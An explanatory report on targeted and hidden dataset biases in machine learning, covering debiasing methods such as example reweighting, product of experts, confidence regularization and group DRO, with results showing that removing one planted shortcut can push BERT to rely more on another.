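# Targeted and hidden dataset biases: what a model learns when debiasing removes only the shortcuts it was told about

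## What are targeted and hidden dataset biases?

A dataset bias, or shortcut, is a feature of training data that predicts the correct answer without being part of the task. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well, then fail on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Since about 2019, researchers have developed debiasing methods, which alter training so that a model relies less on a shortcut. Many of these methods need some indication of which shortcut to act on, and a dataset usually contains several. The shortcut a method acts on is the targeted bias, and any others in the dataset are hidden biases.

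### A case from natural language inference

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means the hypothesis might be true. Researchers built two large datasets for the task, SNLI in 2015 and MultiNLI in 2018, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label.

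The workers often negated a sentence to contradict it, added a purpose or cause to write a neutral one, and used a more general word for entailment, such as "animal" for "dog". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these habits revealed about the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test and argued that genuine inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

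Such a classifier is a partial-input model. In other tasks, too, part of the input can reveal the answer. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which a model that saw only the question, without the passage, scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied word overlap, a shortcut that needs both the premise and the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can reach that answer by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the word check still returns entailment, but that answer is now wrong.

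Training on MultiNLI did little to push a model toward a harder method than the word check. Among training pairs where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 supported the check and 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by adding a second shortcut, "negation only in the premise means contradiction", and keep the first.

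McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every word of each hypothesis also appears in its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailment pairs right. On the non-entailment pairs, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for three types of overlap, where random guessing would score 50%.

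People also found the HANS pairs somewhat hard, with online participants averaging 76%. But they did about equally well on both halves, 75% and 77%, so difficulty does not explain BERT's lopsided errors. BERT could also learn the distinction. After the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it scored close to 100%, although it still failed on some templates they had held back. The models tested here date from 2018 and 2019.

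### Shortcuts, reliance and groups

A task feature is one that the designer wants the model to use, such as the meaning of the two sentences or, in a bird classifier, the shape of the bird. Data alone are not enough to distinguish it from a shortcut. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) define a task feature as one that a dataset designer would identify as useful for the task, and a shortcut as one that is not relevant to the task. They considered counting any feature that perfectly predicts the answer as a task feature, but rejected the idea because labels contain errors and several features may predict the same label.

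What makes a shortcut harmful is a change in its relation to the label. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, write b(x) for the shortcut in an input x, y for the label, p for the training distribution and q for the distribution at test time. The shortcut may be just as common in both, p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), while its meaning differs:

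p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x))

The word "not" signals contradiction in sentences written by hurried crowd workers, but it may not in sentences written by ordinary users. Such a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later meets is called distribution shift. To create a shift artificially, He and colleagues added the name of a label to each SNLI hypothesis. In training, the added label was correct at a set rate and random otherwise, while at test time it was always random. With the rate at 90%, the accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell by about 20%.

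Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting the biased examples does not necessarily help. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new shortcut for ruling out contradiction.

Two numbers describe a shortcut w in a dataset. Its frequency, p(w), is the share of examples that contain it, and its predictiveness, p(y | w), is the share of those examples that have a given label y. About 7% of MultiNLI's training hypotheses contain negation words, and 76% of those hypotheses are contradictions, according to figures in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). Complete word overlap in SNLI is rarer but more predictive. Gururangan and colleagues found it in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the rest. Since the three classes are about equal in size, roughly 3% of all pairs have complete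 overlap, and about 96% of those are entailments. A model that got every such pair wrong would lose only about three points of overall accuracy, so the problem is easy to miss in an ordinary test score.

Reliance is a property of the model, the degree to which its output depends on a given feature. Ravichander and colleagues measure it as p(y′ | w), where y′ is the model's prediction. Suppose a test has two possible answers and a cue that occurs equally often with each. A model that does not use the cue will give each answer about half the time when the cue is present. If it answers "entailment" in 90% of those cases, it relies on the cue. The success of a partial-input model shows that a shortcut is predictive, but a full model trained on the same data might still not use it, so evidence of reliance has to come from the full model's behaviour, as it did with HANS.

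HANS is a challenge set, an evaluation set that isolates one difficult aspect of a task, often by breaking the link between a known shortcut and the label. MNLI-hard, another challenge set, contains the MultiNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

Researchers who know which examples contain a shortcut can also divide an ordinary test set into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that they had placed on land or water backgrounds. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. The second figure is its worst-group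 accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g)

On MultiNLI, with groups defined by label and the presence of negation words, the two figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. Worst-group accuracy accounts only for the attribute used to define the groups. If the photographs of waterbirds also tended to be sharper, that second shortcut would be available in all four groups, and worst-group accuracy might not reveal it.

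In this report, "bias" means a statistical shortcut. Some biases involve a social group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), so a model can use gender to guess hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model had an average accuracy of 94.8% on this task, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes a dataset of online comments in which the label is whether a comment is toxic and the shortcut is whether it concerns a minority group. Other biases, such as negation words and photo backgrounds, don't involve a social group.

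### Hidden from which method?

Ravichander and colleagues introduced the terms "targeted" and "hidden" for an experiment with two planted shortcuts. In their notation, the task feature is t, the targeted bias is w1 and the hidden bias is w2. In the bird example, the shape of the bird is t. If a debiasing method acts on the background, the background is w1 and the sharpness of the photograph is w2.

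Ravichander and colleagues define a bias as hidden if the debiasing method has not acted on it. They use w2 to stand for an unknown bias, but a hidden bias can also be one that researchers know about. A method may miss a shortcut because nobody has described it, or because researchers have named it but have no record of which examples contain it. Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the loss on the worst group and so needs a group label for every training example. Without those labels, it cannot target the background in Waterbirds, however well known that shortcut is. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a method that works without group labels in the training set.

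Researchers may also leave a known shortcut in place because they are working on another. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI twice, once to avoid cues in the hypothesis and once to avoid word overlap and related cues. Both runs used a bias-only model, which sees only the shortcut, to reduce the weight of examples that the shortcut solves. They then tested on both challenge sets.

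| Training | Accuracy on MNLI-hard (hypothesis cues) | Accuracy on HANS (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Debiased against hypothesis cues | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Debiased against word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |

Word overlap is w2 in the second row and w1 in the third, though the dataset and what the researchers know about it are the same in both rows.

The reverse mismatch also occurs, when a method targets a shortcut that nobody has identified. When He and colleagues planted their label-naming word, they gave their debiasing method just a hypothesis-only model, which reflected a suspicion that something in the hypothesis was wrong. That model picked up the planted word along with other cues, and the debiased models lost at most about 5% of their accuracy as the word became more reliable in training.

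### Why a score for w1 is silent about w2

A challenge set for w1 breaks the link between w1 and the label. Its designers have no particular reason to break the link between w2 and the label, and they cannot do so deliberately if they don't know about w2. In MNLI-hard, for instance, examples are selected using only the hypothesis, so word overlap between the premise and hypothesis can still predict entailment.

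Suppose a challenge set has two equally common labels, w1 is random with respect to them, and w2 still agrees with the label in 90% of examples. A model that relies entirely on w1 scores 50%. If debiasing makes it rely entirely on w2 instead, it scores 90%, a gain of 40 points without using t. A model that had learned t imperfectly might also score 90%, so the score alone can't distinguish the two models. If w2 is absent from the challenge set, the score gives no information about it. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) raised the concern that methods that reduce the influence of examples a shortcut can solve might make models biased in some other way.

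The published results are mixed. In the table above, debiasing against hypothesis cues raised the MNLI-hard score by 1.7 points, while the HANS score fell by 1.5. That fall is too small to be evidence of harm, since the ordinary model's HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over four runs. But the results do show that a model can improve on one challenge set without improving on the other.

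He and colleagues also debiased BERT against hypothesis cues, using a closely related method. On non-entailed HANS pairs with lexical overlap, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) rose from 7.8 to 79.8, even though their hypothesis-only model never saw the premise and so could not have captured word overlap. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since they trained the debiased BERT for eight passes over the data and the ordinary one for four. The same method raised the score of an older, simpler model only from 0.5 to 1.7. Improvement on hypothesis cues alone was therefore not enough to predict which of these models would also improve on word overlap.

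## How is a debiasing method told which shortcut to remove?

A training set does not come with a list of its shortcuts, so the designer of a debiasing method has to supply that information another way. Some designers build a bias-only model, which picks out the examples that can be solved with a shortcut. Others label each example with the value of the shortcut, edit the data to change the shortcut, or delete part of the data. All of these describe w1, the targeted bias. A method's coverage is the set of shortcuts it acts on. This set usually includes only the shortcuts the designer described, so w2, the hidden bias, usually stays unchanged.

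### Bias-only models

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model. They then train the main model with a loss that depends on the bias-only model's predictions, so that learning the same strategy does little to reduce the loss. At test time they use only the main model. Karimi Mahabadi et al. and He et al. developed closely related methods at about the same time.

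The designer specifies w1 by choosing the bias-only model's inputs. In one of Clark and colleagues' datasets, which consists of questions about images, the usual answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. For this dataset, they gave the bias-only model only the question type. To capture word overlap in MultiNLI, Utama and colleagues used features such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Ravichander and colleagues planted their own shortcuts, so they could be more exact and set the bias-only probability to 0.5 for every example that did not contain w1.

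He and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They debiased BERT with three bias-only models: one given only the hypothesis, one given the words of both sentences without their order, and one given handcrafted features for word overlap and negation. The handcrafted model had captured the overlap shortcut closely, since on its own it identified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. The table gives the debiased models' F1 scores on those pairs. In the subsequence pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the constituent pairs it is a complete clause from the premise.

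| Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Words without order | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Handcrafted overlap and negation | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The handcrafted model gave the best result on two of the three types, which fits the idea that a closer description of the shortcut helps. But it gave the worst result of the three on lexical overlap, so how closely the description matches the shortcut doesn't fully explain the results.

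Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, found a similar dependence with a method that deletes weights from a trained model. Their ordinary BERT scored 62.0% on HANS and 78.5% on entailed pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. With a hypothesis-only bias model, the scores were 64.3% and 79.0%. They also tried two weak bias models, one very small and one trained on little data, meant for cases where nobody has named the shortcut. These raised the HANS score to about 68%, but the negation score fell to 74.0% and 75.6%. The 0.5-point gain on negation is too small to mean much, but the comparison between bias models is still informative because the loss and the main model were the same.

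### Three losses

A bias-only model's predictions can be used in several ways to train the main model. Here p is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to an example's correct label, and m is the probability that the main model assigns to it.

Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − p:

loss = (1 − p) × (−log m)

An example that can be solved with the shortcut has a p close to 1, so it contributes almost nothing to training. Ravichander and colleagues also divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, which keeps the batch's total weight constant. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a steeper version, debiased focal loss, which squares the weight.

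Reweighting needs some examples on which the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token to MultiNLI hypotheses. The token usually ruled out one of the three labels but did not reveal which of the other two was correct, so the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. The weights were therefore nearly equal, and reweighting worked poorly.

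Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and computes the loss on the result. With two labels, the combined probability of the correct one is

c = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

and the loss is −log c. If p is close to 1, then c is close to 1 for almost any m, and the main model has little to learn from the example. If p is 0.5, then c equals m, and the example counts as it would in ordinary training.

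Clark and colleagues justify the product with an assumption, that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Under that assumption,

P(label | whole input) ∝ P(label | rest of input) × P(label | shortcut) / P(label)

If the labels are equally common, the last term is constant. The bias-only model supplies the probability given the shortcut, which pushes the main model towards the probability given the rest of the input. The rest includes the task feature t, but also w2.

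Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps every example at full weight and changes its target. Their concern was that the other methods prevent a model from learning from examples that happen to contain a shortcut. The procedure is:

1. Train a bias-only model and record p for each example.
2. Train a teacher, an ordinary model with the same architecture as the main model, and record the probability aⱼ that it gives to each label j.
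3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to p:

   sⱼ = aⱼ^(1 − p) / Σₖ aₖ^(1 − p)

4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The main model's target for that label is 0.57 if p is 0.9, and 0.93 if p is 0.1. The main model therefore learns to be less confident on examples where the shortcut works than on those where it fails.

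With a bias-only model for word overlap, confidence regularization raised BERT's HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its MultiNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS. Utama and colleagues reported HANS scores only for models debiased against overlap, and MNLI-hard scores only for models debiased against hypothesis cues, so their comparison can't show whether a model debiased against one shortcut came to rely more on the other.

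### A worked example with two shortcuts

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and w1 and w2 each point to the correct one in 90% of examples, with independent errors. A bias-only model that uses w1 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when w1 is right and 0.1 when w1 is wrong. Reweighting then changes the data as follows.

| w1 | w2 | Share of examples | Weight (1 − p) | Share × weight |
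|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| right | wrong | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| wrong | right | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

After reweighting, the examples where w1 is right have a total weight of 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09, and the examples where it is wrong have the same total. A model that follows w1 would do no better than chance on the weighted data. For w2, the totals are 0.162 and 0.018, so it is still right on 90% of the weighted data.

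Squaring the weights, as debiased focal loss does, gives 0.01 and 0.81. The totals for w1 are then 0.009 and 0.081, so w1 points to the wrong label in 90% of the weighted data, and a model could use it in reverse. The figure for w2 stays at 90%.

Product of experts initially gives examples the same relative influence as reweighting does. An example's influence on the main model depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds for the correct label. The size of this gradient is 1 − c under product of experts and (1 − p)(1 − m) under reweighting. At the start of training, when the main model outputs 0.5, c equals p. The gradients are then 0.1 and 0.9 under product of experts, and 0.05 and 0.45 under reweighting. The ratio is 1 to 9 in both cases, and the twofold difference in gradient size affects only the speed of learning.

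The two losses diverge as m changes, but product of experts also leaves the main model relying on w2. Each shortcut favours its label by 9 to 1, and when both point to the same label, they favour it by 81 to 1. The bias-only model already contributes the 9 to 1 from w1. If the main model can use only w1 and w2, it minimises the loss by ignoring w1 and giving w2's label a probability of 90%.

The effect of confidence regularization is less clear-cut. It weakens both signals in this example, but leaves w2 stronger than w1. If the teacher always gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the average target for the label that a shortcut points to is 0.86 for both w1 and w2 before flattening. After flattening, it is 0.52 for w1 and 0.59 for w2.

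No term in these losses refers to w2. The losses don't imply that a debiased model must switch to w2, because t would give a lower loss than w2 if t always predicts the label and the main model can learn it. But they remove w1 as an alternative and do nothing to discourage the model from using w2.

A designer who knows about w2 can add it to the method. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues extended product of experts to several shortcuts by training a bias-only model for each and multiplying their probabilities with the main model's. In the example, a second bias-only model would supply the 9 to 1 from w2, and training would no longer push the main model to learn either shortcut. Each additional description lets the method cover one more shortcut.

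### When the shortcuts are correlated

The figure for w2 stays at 90% only if the two shortcuts fail independently. Suppose they tend to fail on the same examples, with both right in 87% of cases, both wrong in 7%, and only one right in the remaining 6%, split equally. Each is still right 90% of the time, but after reweighting against w1, w2 is right in only 63% of the weighted data. If the two shortcuts were identical, the figure would be 50%, and the method would remove w2 without anyone having named it.

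Reweighting can also make w2 more reliable. If the shortcuts never fail on the same example, w2 is right in every example where w1 is wrong. Reweighting emphasises those examples, so the reliability of w2 in the weighted data rises from 90% to 94%.

Clark and colleagues tested another kind of dependence, in which a second feature indicated when w1 was reliable. In 80% of the training examples, they began the hypothesis with a token that matched the label with 90% probability and ended it with a "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model saw only the first token, so it made equally confident predictions in both cases.

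Product of experts overcorrected. When the hypothesis ended in "1", the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% an unbiased model would have given it. The main model had learned from the "1" that the bias-only model was probably wrong, and it shifted its output to cancel the error.

Their remedy, learned-mixin, varies the weight of the bias-only model for each input by raising its probabilities to a power g(x), which the main model learns during training. This brought the figure to 34.5%. On real data, however, g(x) sometimes fell to zero while the main model learned the shortcut, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent that. They had no suitable validation data for setting the penalty's strength, so they chose it on the test set.

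### Group labels

A designer can also record the value of w1 for every example, as group DRO requires. Sagawa and colleagues define its objective as:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, increases the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Group DRO helped little at first because large networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large network weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, but stopping training early did, and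 group DRO then scored 77.7%, against 66.0% for ordinary training.

Subsampling is a simpler way to use the same labels. It discards examples at random until all groups are the same size, then trains in the ordinary way. This keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. In CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770. Despite this loss, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* found that subsampling or reweighting groups matched the best methods of 2021, with faster training and no extra settings to tune. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, balancing can reduce the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

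Last-layer retraining needs group labels for only a small part of the data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) builds on the observation that ordinary training teaches a network features of both the object and the background. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains a network on all the data without group labels. It then freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Equal groups guarantee only that the shortcut defining the groups does not affect this dataset, though *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes it as unaffected by spurious features. If w2 still predicts the label in this dataset, the new last layer can give it a large weight.

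The worked example shows the limit for all three methods. If the groups are defined by the label and w1, then w2 is right in 90% of the examples within every group, and making the groups equal does not change that. However, supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggested that group DRO could keep worst-group accuracy high even with imperfectly specified groups.

Recording w2 as well would solve the problem but would soon leave too little data. With 1,000 examples in the proportions above, grouping by label and w1 gives a smallest group of about 50, and subsampling keeps 200 examples. Grouping by w2 as well reduces the smallest group to about 5, and subsampling keeps 40.

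Group labels can influence a model even when its training loss doesn't use them. Researchers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best validation score. If that score is worst-group accuracy, which is calculated using group labels, they will tend to pick a model that avoids the shortcut those labels identify. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* found that group information mattered more for this selection than for training.

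### Filtering and editing the data

Filtering removes examples before training. Ravichander and colleagues treat it as a special case of reweighting in which biased examples have a weight of zero. As the shortcut became more frequent in one of their datasets, filtering's performance fell more than any other method's they compared, because fewer examples remained.

The result also depends on which examples the filter removes. He and colleagues deleted every example that a bias-only model classified correctly. In the worked example, this would keep only the 10% of examples where w1 is wrong, so w1 would always indicate the wrong label, while w2 would still be right 90% of the time. Their results with the handcrafted bias-only model resemble this reversal. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, ordinary BERT had F1 scores of 67.2 for entailment and 7.8 for non-entailment. After filtering, the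 scores were 10.0 and 66.0. Always giving the same answer yields an F1 score of 66.7 for that answer, so BERT had switched from almost always answering "entailment" to almost always answering "non-entailment". Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. He and colleagues' own method, which is equivalent to product of experts, kept it at 81.7% with the same bias-only model.

Edits add examples in which the shortcut has a different value. McCoy and colleagues used this kind of targeted augmentation against word overlap when they added HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI. Augmentation can encode prior knowledge about a task, according to He and colleagues. For instance, swapping male and female names should not change which noun a pronoun refers to, so a designer can make the swap and keep the label.

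Suppose a designer copies every example in the worked illustration, changing w1 in the copy but keeping the label. Each value of w1 then occurs equally often with both labels. The copy keeps the original's w2, so w2 still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Changing only t and the label would balance every other feature, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, because each would occur once with each label. But this requires an exact description of the task feature instead of the shortcut, and people who write such edits by hand may introduce their own writing habits into the data.

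### Later use of the methods

Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2022 and remain useful as baselines. Researchers developed the text methods on models such as BERT. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares a new method with the best published scores for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. On HANS, those scores were 68.6%, 64.6% and 69.1% respectively, against 62.4% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered accuracy by about three points, while the other two stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training. The scores come from different papers, so the smaller differences may reflect details of training.

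*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested debiasing methods on images, comparing group DRO and DFR as baselines with newer methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. The tests were meant to resemble medical imaging, with few examples and a very strong shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a form of augmentation, was the most consistently effective method. It uses a program to search for a small change to an image that would reverse the model's decision, then adds the changed images to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

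Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels with the true labels and again with labels from an automated tool that clusters explanations of the model's decisions. The tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Even with true labels, choosing between models became unreliable because the validation sets contained so few examples from the smallest groups.

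## What does a language model learn when only one of two planted biases is removed?

A model trained with a loss that penalises w1 and ignores w2 can reduce its error by learning the task feature t or by relying more on w2. It is hard to tell which happens in a real dataset, because nobody has a complete list of its shortcuts. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built six datasets in which they knew t and had planted two shortcuts, w1 and w2. They trained BERT on each dataset with three debiasing methods aimed at w1, then measured how far the models followed w2. With reweighting and product of experts, reliance on w2 rose on every task. With confidence regularization, it rose on three tasks and fell on the other three.

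### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

Each example is a pair of sequences with one of two labels. Three of the tasks use lists of ten numbers, to limit the influence of anything BERT had already learned about language. The other three use English sentences.

| Task | What decides the label (t) | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first number in list 1 is larger than the first number in list 2 | 5,000 |
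| Sum of numbers | Whether the first five numbers in list 1 have a larger sum than those in list 2 | 5,000 |
| Factorization | Whether the sum of the first five numbers in either list is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 5,000 |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | 2,808 |
| Logical inference | Whether a statement containing "and" and "or" follows from a list of people | 20,000 |
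| Commonsense inference | Which of two people or things a pronoun refers to | 2,080 |

In every task, w1 is a token associated with a label, and w2 is an overlap between the two sequences. In the number tasks, w1 is a "1" in either list for one label and a "2" for the other. The w2 overlap is a match between the last numbers of the two lists for the first label, and between the second-to-last numbers for the other.

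The lexical task uses sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence ending in "illness". To plant w1, Ravichander and colleagues replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailment pairs and with "love" in some non-entailment pairs. To plant w2, they put "What we think" or "What we believe" in front of each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in entailment pairs and different phrases in non-entailment pairs. None of these edits affects whether "sickness" and "illness" are synonyms.

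Every shortcut has a cue for each label. If only one label had a cue, a model could treat the cue's absence as evidence for the other label. Some examples contain no cue at all.

### Reading reliance from the predictions

The reliance scores below are values of p(y′ | w), here the share of examples containing a shortcut in which the model chooses the label that the shortcut points to. For w1, the calculation averages over the other two features:

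p(y′ | w1) = Σₜ Σ_w2 p(y′ | w1, w2, t) · p(w2) · p(t)

This formula is valid only if w1, w2 and t are independent of each other. They can't be independent in the training data, where all three predict the label, so they must be independent in the data used for measurement. There, a score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't rely on w1, and a score of 1 means that it always follows w1. A score below 0.5 means that it tends to choose the opposite label to the one w1 indicates.

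The score could be misleading if w1 and w2 were not independent. If they pointed to the same label in 90% of test examples, a model that used only w2 would still score 0.9 on w1.

Ravichander and colleagues also measured accuracy on test examples that contain neither shortcut, where a model has to use t or guess.

### The shift to the hidden bias

The clearest shifts occurred on three tasks that BERT did not learn well. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

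| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical inference | Reliance on w1 | 0.902 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.418 |
| Lexical inference | Reliance on w2 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Lexical inference | Accuracy without shortcuts | 0.676 | 0.671 | 0.701 | 0.666 |
| Factorization | Reliance on w1 | 0.979 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.547 |
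| Factorization | Reliance on w2 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Factorization | Accuracy without shortcuts | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Commonsense inference | Reliance on w1 | 0.924 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.683 |
| Commonsense inference | Reliance on w2 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| Commonsense inference | Accuracy without shortcuts | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.498 |

In lexical inference, reweighting and product of experts reduced reliance on w1, the shortcut they targeted, from 0.902 to about 0.49. But the models then followed w2 in practically every example that contained it, so a researcher who tested only for w1 would have wrongly concluded that the debiasing had worked. Accuracy without shortcuts fell by half a point under reweighting and rose by 2.5 points under product of experts, so the models had learned little more about synonyms.

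The ordinary models already used w2 to some extent, but their use of w1 may have masked how much. Suppose that half of the examples containing w2 also contain w1, and that a model follows w1 when it is present and w2 otherwise. This model scores 1 on w1 but 0.75 on w2, because it follows w2 in all the examples without w1 and agrees with it by chance in half of the rest. If it stops using w1 and learns nothing new, its w2 score rises to 1. The actual proportions may have differed, but the ordinary scores for lexical and commonsense inference are close to this pattern. A higher w2 score therefore shows that the model now relies on w2 for more of its answers, not necessarily that it learned w2 during debiasing.

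On the other three tasks, BERT could learn more of t.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Reliance on w1 | 0.986 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| Greater number | Reliance on w2 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Greater number | Accuracy without shortcuts | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.855 |
| Sum of numbers | Reliance on w1 | 0.978 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.590 |
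| Sum of numbers | Reliance on w2 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Sum of numbers | Accuracy without shortcuts | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| Logical inference | Reliance on w1 | 0.847 | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.553 |
| Logical inference | Reliance on w2 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Logical inference | Accuracy without shortcuts | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.991 |

Debiasing came closest to working as intended on the greater-number task. The ordinary model had learned the task, answering 94.5% of the shortcut-free examples correctly, but it still followed w1 in 98.6% of the examples that contained it. After reweighting or product of experts, the model stopped following w1 and relied on w2 only slightly more than before.

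The result was different for logical inference, where the reweighted model was right on 99.7% of the shortcut-free examples but followed w2 in 90.4% of the examples that contained it. Since t and w2 are independent in the test data, they should disagree in about half of those examples. Even if the model always answered correctly when they agreed, it must have chosen w2's label in about 81% of the cases where they disagreed. The same calculation gives at least 27% for the ordinary model. A model that is highly accurate on data without shortcuts may therefore still follow a shortcut when one is available.

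### Does debiasing "consistently" increase reliance on w2?

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing against w1 "consistently increases" a model's reliance on w2. For reweighting and product of experts, this is true of all 12 combinations of task and method. The increase ranges from 0.02 for product of experts on the sum of numbers to 0.31 for reweighting on factorization. The results do not include the spread across seeds, so the smallest increase could be noise.

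Reliance on w2 rose consistently under two of the methods, but not under the third, confidence regularization. With that method, it rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on greater number, factorization and lexical inference, but fell by 0.04 on the sum of numbers, 0.01 on logical inference and 0.08 on commonsense inference.

The difference probably comes from how each method treats examples that contain w1. Under reweighting, the model learns almost entirely from the other examples, where nothing discourages it from using w2. Confidence regularization keeps the w1 examples and trains the model to give both labels nearly equal probabilities on them. Some of these examples also contain w2, so the model learns to be unsure when w2 is present too. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that the method encourages uncertainty on biased examples, though they did not test this explanation separately.

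That uncertainty also weakens the model's use of t. In examples without w1, the bias-only probability is 0.5, which reduces a teacher's confidence of 0.95 to a target of 0.81. Accuracy without shortcuts fell by 9 points on greater number and by about 6 on the sum of numbers. The method also removed w1 less reliably. In commonsense inference, the model still scored 0.683 on w1 and 0.652 on w2, while its accuracy without shortcuts was no better than chance. In lexical inference, the method overcorrected, and the model tended to choose the label opposite to the one w1 indicated.

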